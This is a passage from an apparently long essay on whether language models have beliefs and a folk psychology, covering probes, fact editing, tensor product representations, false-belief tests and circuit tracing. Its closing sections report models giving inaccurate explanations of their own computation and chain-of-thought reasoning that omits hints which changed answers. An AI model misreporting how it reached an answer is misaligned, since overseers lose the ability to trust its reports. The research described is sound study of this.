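One reply is that the sentences may be stored separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where it is hard to find, yet the user can still delete that sentence and keep the rest of the document. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden system like this would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must give some reason to expect one.

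Other critics suggest that beliefs may be patterns of activation. "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A's hidden units, and no other sentence produces exactly that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs persist even when we aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they may not have thought about it until now. An activation pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, and Network A can have only one at a time.

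A disposition to produce the pattern would last even when the pattern is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the network's dispositions are not separate causes, because the same weights underlie all of them. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, his belief about the train could not have been at work while his belief about the hotel was not.

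This last reply applies to language models as much as to Network A, but the objection to activations applies less well to them. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, and it can use the vectors for earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Activations from the email about Tuesday can therefore affect a reply many messages later, alongside activations from every other email.

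In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a system can have while they are inactive, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. He expects a neural network's dispositional attitudes to be in its weights and its occurrent attitudes to be in its activations. If a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France, that belief is in its weights even when nobody is using the model. The assistant's belief about the meeting doesn't fit neatly into either category. It isn't in the weights, because the emails arrived after training, but it can go unused for most of a conversation and then affect an answer.

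### Reading propositions and editing facts

Researchers have used probes to look for whole propositions in activations. In work that Chalmers describes, Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) gave a network text about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to detect whether the chest contained the key. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used a probe to detect whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, so it was using the information that the probe had detected.

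Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a language model's vectors for punctuation marks carry information about whether the preceding sentence is true, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Such information is closer to belief than a pattern for "Tuesday" is, because to believe something is to take it to be true. But whoever trains such a probe must already know which sentences are true, which is easy in Othello but hard almost everywhere else.

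Other researchers have tried to change a single fact, as Henry's nap did. Meng and colleagues (2022) worked with the language model GPT-J in roughly these steps:

1. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris".
2. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer did.
3. They put the original activations back in one place at a time to see which restored "Paris". Apart from the last token in the last layer, activations in a middle layer mattered most.
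4. They retrained that layer to produce "Rome" instead.

The edited model gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. A person with the same false belief would give the same advice. But Chalmers reports that later tests found the change fragile. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to depend on particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

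If the model stored facts as Network A does, with every weight helping to store many of them, changing one fact should disturb unrelated ones. Here, the edit instead failed to change a sentence that it should have changed. The model may store the link from the tower to its city separately from the link back. If so, its memory is divided into parts, but the parts don't match beliefs, because what common sense counts as one belief is stored in several of them.

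### Separate parts in distributed activations

McCoy and colleagues edited activations instead of weights, and tested whether vectors that look like unstructured lists of numbers can contain separate parts. They started from the fact that adding word vectors together loses the order of the words. Suppose a network represents Anna as (1, 2) and Ben as (3, 1). The two vectors add up to (4, 3) whether Anna emailed Ben or Ben emailed Anna.

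Paul Smolensky, one of the authors, proposed a solution in 1990 called a tensor product representation. It pairs each item, or filler, with a vector for its role. If the sender's role is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 1), we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a small grid, and then add the grids together:

| Sentence | Sum without roles | Sum with roles |
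|---|---|---|
| Anna emailed Ben | (4, 3) | top row 1, 3; bottom row 2, 1 |
| Ben emailed Anna | (4, 3) | top row 3, 1; bottom row 1, 2 |

The full formula, where *f* is a filler, *r* is its role and ⊗ stands for this multiplication, is

W(Σ f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b

W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so each pair may affect every number in the final vector, and nobody could find Ben by looking at the numbers. But the vector is still a sum, so information can be separated even when it is spread across the whole vector. A researcher who knows the formula can subtract "Ben as recipient" and add "Carl as recipient" without changing the information about Anna.

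McCoy and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to the vectors of existing networks, then replaced the original vectors with the ones the formulas produced. Their most thorough test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. With the best choice of roles, the average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's.

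They then edited parts of the model's representations. When the model was working out −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. When the model was given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they edited its representations so that "polite" described the economists. In 98 per cent of cases, the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. To move a word to a new role, they usually had to edit the vectors of other tokens too, which resembles the word processor's scattered sentence.

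This is the sort of hidden separability that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument. It also weakens their claim that different networks storing the same information need not have anything in common. McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models and in small networks of several designs, although the numbers in the vectors differ between networks.

McCoy and colleagues say that their results count against eliminativism, by which they mean the view that theories of thinking can do without symbols, not the view that beliefs do not exist. They favour "limitivism", the view that networks approach a symbol system without quite becoming one. For instance, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's vector for the final full stop. It was right 71 per cent of the time with vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and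 96 per cent of the time with the formula's cleaner versions of the same vectors, which suggests that the original vectors contain the structure in a noisy form.

The researchers chose in advance which roles to look for and used artificial tasks, so the results don't show how much of a model's ordinary processing has this structure. A structured representation also isn't the same as a belief. When GPT-OSS turns "The spy helped the poet" into the passive, it has to represent who helped whom, but it needn't believe that any spy helped anyone.

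### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. For each layer, they measured how a small change to a token's vector affects the vectors in the final layer, both for that token and for later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

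J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to output, not just what it will output next in one text. The researchers use this measure, called the Jacobian lens, to find the vector direction that corresponds to each word in the model's vocabulary. Vectors that combine a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space.

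In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a representation's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

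Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link with speech was inevitable, because they defined the lens by its effects on output. More surprisingly, the same representations also take part in reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When the model silently evaluated 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". With its J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently, but it did worse at more complex reasoning.

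Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they mostly can't. In another of the experiments, the model read the same passage about past events after two different questions. "Past" appeared in the lens when the model had to say when the events took place, but not when it had to predict the next word, although it still chose a word in the right tense. The model used the information in both cases but had it in reportable form in only one. Someone who thinks beliefs must be available for speech and for many kinds of reasoning should therefore not count everything a probe detects as a belief.

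Outside scrutiny is valuable because Anthropic was studying its own model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that Anthropic's paper changed while they were discussing it with Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The lens's main limitation for studying belief is that it finds only single words. If it showed "meeting", "Tuesday" and "Thursday", those words wouldn't show whether the assistant took the meeting to have moved from Tuesday to Thursday or from Thursday to Tuesday.

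### When is a state a representation?

Machine-learning researchers often call any activity between a network's input and output a representation, and in that sense language models trivially have representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter standard. On this standard, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman considers these conditions sufficient but doesn't claim they are necessary.

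The condition about information has a precise form. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) measures how uncertain z is, and H(z | R) how uncertain it remains once we know R. If the meeting is equally likely to be on Tuesday or Thursday, H(z) is 1 bit. A state that always matches the day leaves no uncertainty and so carries 1 bit. A state that matches it three times in four leaves about 0.81 bits, and carries only 0.19.

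Yetman adds the other conditions because carrying information is too easy a condition to meet on its own. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. For a walker who uses the map to find her way, it represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing she does with it depends on what ink the factory had. She doesn't have to succeed, either. She is still using the map if she always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost.

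Suppose the assistant has a state that matches the day in the emails. If changing that state changes both the assistant's warning about the dentist and its offer of Thursday, however the user phrases her questions, the state probably meets Yetman's conditions. Yetman argues that some language model behaviour depends on representations and not just on memorised responses, but remains neutral on whether any of these representations are beliefs. The conditions cover meaning and causal influence but don't require a separate state for each feature, so one state could meet them for several features at once.

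### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond representations and identify a system's propositional attitudes. He proposes a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a network's computations, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list its attitudes over time. His own example is a chess program. For the assistant, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the user's appointments do not clash.
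- Judgement (probability 0.9): the meeting is on Tuesday.
- Judgement (probability 0.95): the dentist's appointment is on Tuesday.
- Action: warn the user.

The log has to record whole propositions, because a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitudes toward them, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

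Chalmers thinks no current method comes close to producing such a log. Most probes and edits deal with one proposition at a time, which the researcher has to choose beforehand, so they can't reveal a thought that nobody expected. They also apply mainly to belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse auto-encoders are more open-ended. These are networks that re-describe activations using a few active units out of a very large number. In a 2024 study of an earlier Claude model, the largest had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model keep bringing up the bridge. But such units mostly correspond to concepts, not propositions. A chain of thought consists of propositions, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the model's processing.

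Some obstacles would remain even with better tools. Anyone who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday arguably also believes that it is on Tuesday or on the moon, along with endless similar claims, so the log must leave most beliefs out. What a belief is about may also depend on the system's surroundings. If two companies gave identical assistants identical emails, the assistants would have beliefs about two different meetings, and examining their internal states would not reveal the difference. Philosophers also have no complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

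Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. Researchers can then study these attitudes without first deciding whether AI systems have minds, but they couldn't tell from a successful log of an assistant's attitudes whether it literally believes anything. Chalmers treats that as a further question and suspects that it is partly verbal, because "belief" may cover several notions.

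### What would a failure count against?

All three parts of propositional modularity have some support in the states that a model forms while it reads. McCoy and colleagues could identify what part of a vector stood for and change it without changing the rest, and the model's answers usually changed to match the new meaning. The evidence for separate beliefs in the weights is much weaker. The Eiffel Tower edit shows that stored facts have meanings and effects, but the researchers changed something narrower than a belief.

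Even the best of these experiments doesn't reproduce Clouseau's case. Suppose an email and a calendar entry both tell the assistant that the meeting is on Tuesday. Removing either would leave its answer unchanged, since the other is enough. To find out which one it used, a researcher would have to trace the activations from both sources to the reply. She might find that both always contribute a little. According to common sense, a person can act on two beliefs together, but sometimes acts on only one of them.

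If a model failed such a test, the tools might be to blame. An edit that doesn't change how the model completes "Rome has a tower called" may have missed part of what the model stores. If better tools gave the same result, the failure would be evidence that the model lacks beliefs only if people do better on the same test. That is hard to check, because researchers can't examine a brain in nearly as much detail as a network. If human memory works like Network A, the failure would instead be evidence against folk psychology, provided that Ramsey and colleagues are right about what folk psychology claims.

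Henry's nap is weak evidence that beliefs are stored separately. He would have looked for his keys in the refrigerator before the nap but not after it, and that change doesn't require a separate part of his brain for each belief. Clouseau is a better example, because he could say the same things about the butler whichever belief he used. If there is always a fact about which one he used, it has to be found in his inner workings. But we could accept that there is sometimes no such fact and keep nearly all of our other common-sense views about belief, and Lewis's method allows for a description that is only roughly true. If neither brains nor language models stored beliefs separately, it would be more reasonable to conclude that Ramsey and colleagues had required too much of a belief than that nobody had ever believed anything.

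## Does a language model have a folk psychology of its own?

Suppose the user's assistant notices that the meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and nobody told a colleague, Ben. The user asks where Ben will be on Tuesday afternoon, and the assistant replies, "In the meeting room. He thinks the meeting is still on Tuesday." The assistant is the interpreter and Ben is the target, so Stich and Ravenscroft's distinction applies directly. The assistant's folk psychology is either whatever in the network produces its remarks about Ben (the internal account) or the generalisations about minds that it accepts (the external account).

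Stich and Ravenscroft's five capacities were describing, explaining, predicting, silently anticipating and recognising generalisations. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can describe and predict, using the false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong.

### The false-belief task

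In one item from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The item ends with one of two unfinished sentences:

- "Sean thinks the book is in the ..."
- "Sean goes to get the book from the ..."

The first requires the model to describe Sean's belief, and the second to predict what he will do. Both should end with "box". In a control version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the correct answer is "basket". Without the control, a model could answer correctly every time by naming the place where the book started.

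Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and three colleagues wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each, so that GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, couldn't have memorised them. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two places:

log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If "box" has a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive number counts as choosing the box. GPT-3 chose correctly 74.5 per cent of the time. People scored 82.7 per cent after the researchers excluded nearly half of the 1,156 online participants, mostly for getting simple questions about the book's location wrong. With everyone included, human accuracy was 55.8 per cent. The researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the location questions named neither place, which suggests that these participants weren't paying attention.

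Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that Kosinski thought this ability had emerged from language modelling. It also reports that Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broader set of tests.

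Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the stories about Sean and others to 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, against 50 for guessing. The most accurate, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent, the same as GPT-3. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in size. The researchers left out the leading commercial models because their developers disclose too little about their training, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

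### What happens when researchers reword the stories?

In another well-known item, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories so that the character was no longer mistaken. GPT-3.5 often still gave the answer that fit the original story.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new test items based on Ullman's principles. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out a chain of thought before answering. The models were almost perfect on the classic stories and did well on most of the altered ones, but none fully solved the items in which the container was transparent or the object lay on something instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent-container items, and the other models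 scored zero on them.

In one of these items, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu will see it as soon as he comes back. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that such items are hard because they require picturing the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* likewise reports that many errors on these tests come from a model's poor grasp of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A researcher could check by first asking the model whether Adu can see the flower from the door. If the model answers yes and still predicts that he will go to the chest, it has understood the room but not how seeing affects belief. There were only two items of each kind, so the scores are rough.

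De Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores from an earlier benchmark that suggest a bias towards treating characters' beliefs as false. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 100 per cent on stories in which a character had a false belief, but only 36 per cent when the character's belief was true. A model that labelled every belief false would score 100 and 0 per cent. A test with only false-belief stories would have missed o1-preview's errors.

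### Explaining, acting and the remaining capacities

De Haan and colleagues also tested the models' explanations, either by asking why a character believed or said something or by reading the models' reasoning. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. GPT-5 got full marks on all the "Strange Stories", which involve lies, sarcasm and double bluffs.

A model's explanation doesn't necessarily show how it reached its answer, though. In another item, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". With extended reasoning turned off, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained just as fluently that Jake would remember the toys.

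Predicting what people will do is more useful if a model can act on the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models don't always behave in line with what they say about other people's minds. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, therefore asked models to make other characters hold particular beliefs. To make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model might send him in to see it, send him out and then move it.

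There were 120 such goals, each set in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of them and was the only one of six models to do better than people. But its results varied more between settings than people's did, even though the underlying problems were the same. The comparison is also imperfect because people moved the characters with a mouse. The newest models in this study and in de Haan and colleagues' came out in 2025, and later ones may do better.

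None of these studies directly tests silent anticipation, as when spectators look towards the manager before anyone asks what he will do. The sentence "Sean goes to get the book from the ..." comes closest because it doesn't mention thinking, but it still prompts the model for a prediction. A better test would be to look inside the network for an expectation about Sean before the text prompts a prediction.

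These researchers also didn't ask models which generalisations about minds they accept, such as the one involving Henry's pet scorpion. Such questions are the most direct test of whether a model has a folk psychology in the external sense. A false-belief task shows only whether the model's answers fit a platitude, such as that people expect an object to be where they left it if they didn't see it move. The answers about Adu's flower conflict with a different platitude, that people notice what is in plain view.

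### Tracing a character's belief through the network

The internal question is what in the model produces these answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on two models with about 7 billion parameters each and could decode a character's belief separately from the true state of affairs. The survey also reports that a model's representation of a character's belief can shift with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, while its representation of the facts stays fairly stable. The fragility in models' answers therefore also appears in their internal representations of belief.

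Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail in Meta's Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer to the question is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations for the final token from the second story into the first, one layer at a time:

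- When they copied a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea".
- When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

Beer is the first drink in its story, as tea is in the other, so the middle layers carry something like "the first drink", which the model uses to retrieve the word from the story. The model also tracks who can see whom. Some stories include a sentence saying that one character can't observe the other, and the model correctly answers "unknown" when asked what that character believes about the other's drink. When the researchers replaced the activations for that sentence with those from a story in which the character could observe the other, the model named the drink.

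Steele and colleagues used even simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three families of smaller models, they found one part of the activations that holds a colour (the "slot") and another that selects whose colour to report (the "router"). Copying the slot from a text with a different colour changed the model's answer, whether the question was about Anna's belief or about the real cup. Copying the router made the model switch between Anna's colour and the real one without bringing in a colour from the other text, so nothing in the slot marks "blue" as something Anna believes.

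The same slot holds beliefs the model has to infer. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see someone repaint it red, the model has to infer that she thinks it is blue. Changing whom she saw changed the answer in 99 per cent of cases.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mindreading on the standard view requires at least representing attitudes such as belief and desire, representing their contents, and understanding how these attitudes are related. The slot seems to supply a content, and the router something like an attitude, but Steele and colleagues did not test how the models relate beliefs to desires or actions. They used short, formulaic stories, as did Prakash and colleagues, who examined only stories that the model had answered correctly. The findings show that models can track a belief systematically, but do not show that they did so when they went wrong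 about Adu.

### Regularities of language, a tacit theory or simulation?

There are at least three explanations of how the assistant might work out where Ben will be. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | How it would work out where Ben will be | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities of language | It continues the text as similar texts usually continue. | It makes mistakes when a story sounds familiar but the facts about who knows what have changed. |
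| Tacit theory | It applies stored principles about what people see, believe and do. | Changing what the network represents Ben as having seen changes every answer that depends on it, however the question is worded. |
| Simulation | It takes on Ben's information and works out what it would do itself. | Changing how the model makes its own choices changes its predictions about other people in the same way. |

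Adu's flower is the kind of mistake that the first explanation predicts. Trott and colleagues found another sign of learned regularities. Both people and models were more likely to say that the book was in the box, where Sean had left it, after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get", probably because people often write "she thinks that" when they doubt what follows. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the 41 models, so exposure to language could account for it. But whether Sean had seen the book being moved affected people's answers much more than any model's. Something besides language statistics, at least as these models learned them, probably helps people keep track of what others know.

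Explaining a model's answers by regularities of language doesn't rule out the other explanations, because the model could learn a theory from those regularities. The rival to a tacit theory is the narrower idea that the model only matches a story to familiar wording. Prakash and colleagues' results count against that idea for the stories they tested, because the model represented who could see whom and used this to find the answer. This process resembles a tacit theory, but "find what the character saw and report it" may belong in Stich and Ravenscroft's book of rules rather than their book of facts.

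If models have a tacit theory, it may not be in a part of the network reserved for reasoning about minds. Some philosophers and psychologists think people have a special module for understanding others. Steele and colleagues say that a companion paper found that models use the same slot and router when they read about fictional, counterfactual, and past or future situations. Keeping track of what Anna believes may therefore be one use of a general ability to keep different versions of the facts apart.

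The shared slot is also partly consistent with simulation, since the model uses the same mechanism for Anna's colour and the real one. De Haan and colleagues observed that reasoning models sometimes pick out what a character knows before answering, which resembles pretending to be in that character's position. But someone using a theory might take the same step, and simulation also requires the model to use its own decision-making.

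Researchers could test this directly by training a model to prefer risky bets in its own choices, then asking it what other people would choose. If the model predicts other people's choices by simulating them, it should now expect them to take more risks, whereas if it relies on a separate theory, its predictions should stay much the same. The researchers would have to check that the training hadn't simply made the model write about risk more often.

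### Children, apes and language models

Psychologists face the same uncertainty about children and apes. A six-year-old who says that Sean will look in the box gives the answer the platitudes support, but she may have used a theory, a simulation or some simpler rule. Apes can't answer such questions, so researchers rely on their behaviour. A chimpanzee that seems to take a rival's beliefs into account may only have learned how animals behave after their view is blocked.

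*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* sets out two opposing responses to a model that passes the test. On the "duck test" view, we should credit the model with the ability if we would credit an infant or an ape on the same evidence. On the "axiomatic rejection" view, a language model can't have the ability, perhaps because it has no body or social life, so its success only shows that the test is flawed. Someone who judges an interpreter by its processing need not accept this second view, which makes the test useless for deciding whether models have the ability. She can accept that the test works for people, who probably all solve it in similar ways, and wait for evidence about how models solve it.

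The philosopher Marta Halina has suggested a way to make behaviour more informative. Closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head look different, but all stop someone from seeing. An animal that responds to all three in the same way is probably tracking whether the other can see, rather than reacting to one familiar cue. Researchers can vary the stories they give a model in the same way. The models that allowed for Sean's absence but not for a transparent container had learned some of what matters to seeing, but didn't apply it everywhere that people do. If a later model passed every such variation, its answers would fit our platitudes about seeing and believing, but researchers would still have to look inside it to learn whether it had a theory, simulated the characters or did something else.

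## When outputs and inner workings disagree, which should count?

Researchers who look inside a model sometimes find a process that they would not have guessed from its answers. In other cases, a new kind of test shows that a model's ordinary outputs gave the wrong impression.

### A right answer with a wrong explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59. It answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn at school.

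The researchers then traced how the model had arrived at "95". Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, is to train a more readable network to imitate part of the model's processing. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. By following which features influenced which others, the researchers found two paths running side by side:

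- One path estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The traced computation did not include carrying a 1.

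Someone who judged the model by its outputs would rightly conclude that it can add two-digit numbers. He would go wrong only if he also believed its explanation of how it adds them. Testing it on more sums might have made him suspicious, because the method it described and the one it used should produce different mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and she makes this mistake only when there is something to carry. A bad estimate of size could make the answer ten too high or ten too low, whether or not there was anything to carry. But if the model made no mistakes, its answers would not show him which method it used.

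Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation is wrong because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced right answers. Nothing forced its explanations to match its method. In Sellars's story, Jones taught Dick to report his own thoughts by checking the reports against Dick's behaviour. That kind of check would have missed this error, since the school method also gives "95".

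A model that uses this unusual method may still really be adding. People also memorise the sums of single digits, and the model uses the method in quite different settings. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model read a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

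### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the next case, the model's answers were also right, but they suggested an understanding it didn't have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

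It would be natural to conclude that the network had learned how gravity works. But Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately, from their geometry, before Isaac Newton explained them with a law that applies to much else:

F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

Here F is the force between two bodies, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network already worked with masses and distances, it should need only a few examples to learn to output forces.

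Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it a little further, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)) and not on distance. When they gave a much simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

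Someone who saw only the predicted orbits would have overrated the network, but further behavioural tests exposed the difference without any need to examine its internal mechanisms. Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how the network adapts to new tasks, partly because those mechanisms are hard to understand and may not show how it will behave on new data.

Because further training changes a network's weights, a supporter of the behavioural criterion has to decide whether a system's possible outputs include those it would produce after such training. If they include outputs after any amount of training, almost any network could count as knowing physics. But excluding further training altogether means ignoring how quickly a system learns, which most people would consider relevant to its intelligence.

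Vafa and colleagues avoided this complication in a smaller trial with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without saying the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and most of their predictions were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so a physics quiz would have made them look better than this test did. The trial covered only five solar systems, though, and newer models may do better.

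Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the original network to find out why it had failed. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring tokens were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only partly. When the researchers used a straight-line fit to read positions from the vectors, R² was about 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of positions can't compute distances, so it can't find a law that depends on them.

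This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have used information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored the map in a way that a straight-line fit would miss.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing the design. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian force. Vafa and colleagues' test had shown that the original network lacked the law, and looking inside helped to explain why and to show how to fix it.

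### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum only after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might seem more trustworthy. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe research that tested this with multiple-choice exam questions:

1. The researchers asked a model a question and recorded its answer.
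2. They asked again with a hint, such as the answer a person had supposedly given.
3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

When the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably think the model had chosen its answer on the merits. They could find out otherwise with a purely behavioural test, by removing the hint and asking again. They could also change one of the written steps and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same whatever the change, the model probably hadn't relied on that step.

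These tests show that the text omits something, but not why. Some researchers interpreted the omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues object that it is unclear how often we should expect a model to mention a hint, and that researchers still disagree about how a model's written reasoning relates to the process that produces its answers. The model may also have had no information it could put into words about the hint's influence, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have had none about its two paths.

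Researchers were still cautious about such text in 2026. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe models' reports of their own activity as often misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found in the same year that a model can do arithmetic without writing it out, which is another reason for caution. The figures on hints come from models released by 2025, so they may not hold for newer ones.

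The order of the steps can also mislead. In a maths example discussed on the Alignment Forum page for Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude settles on the number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. Even if every step is valid, the model did not get the number from them.

### Why probes for truth can fail

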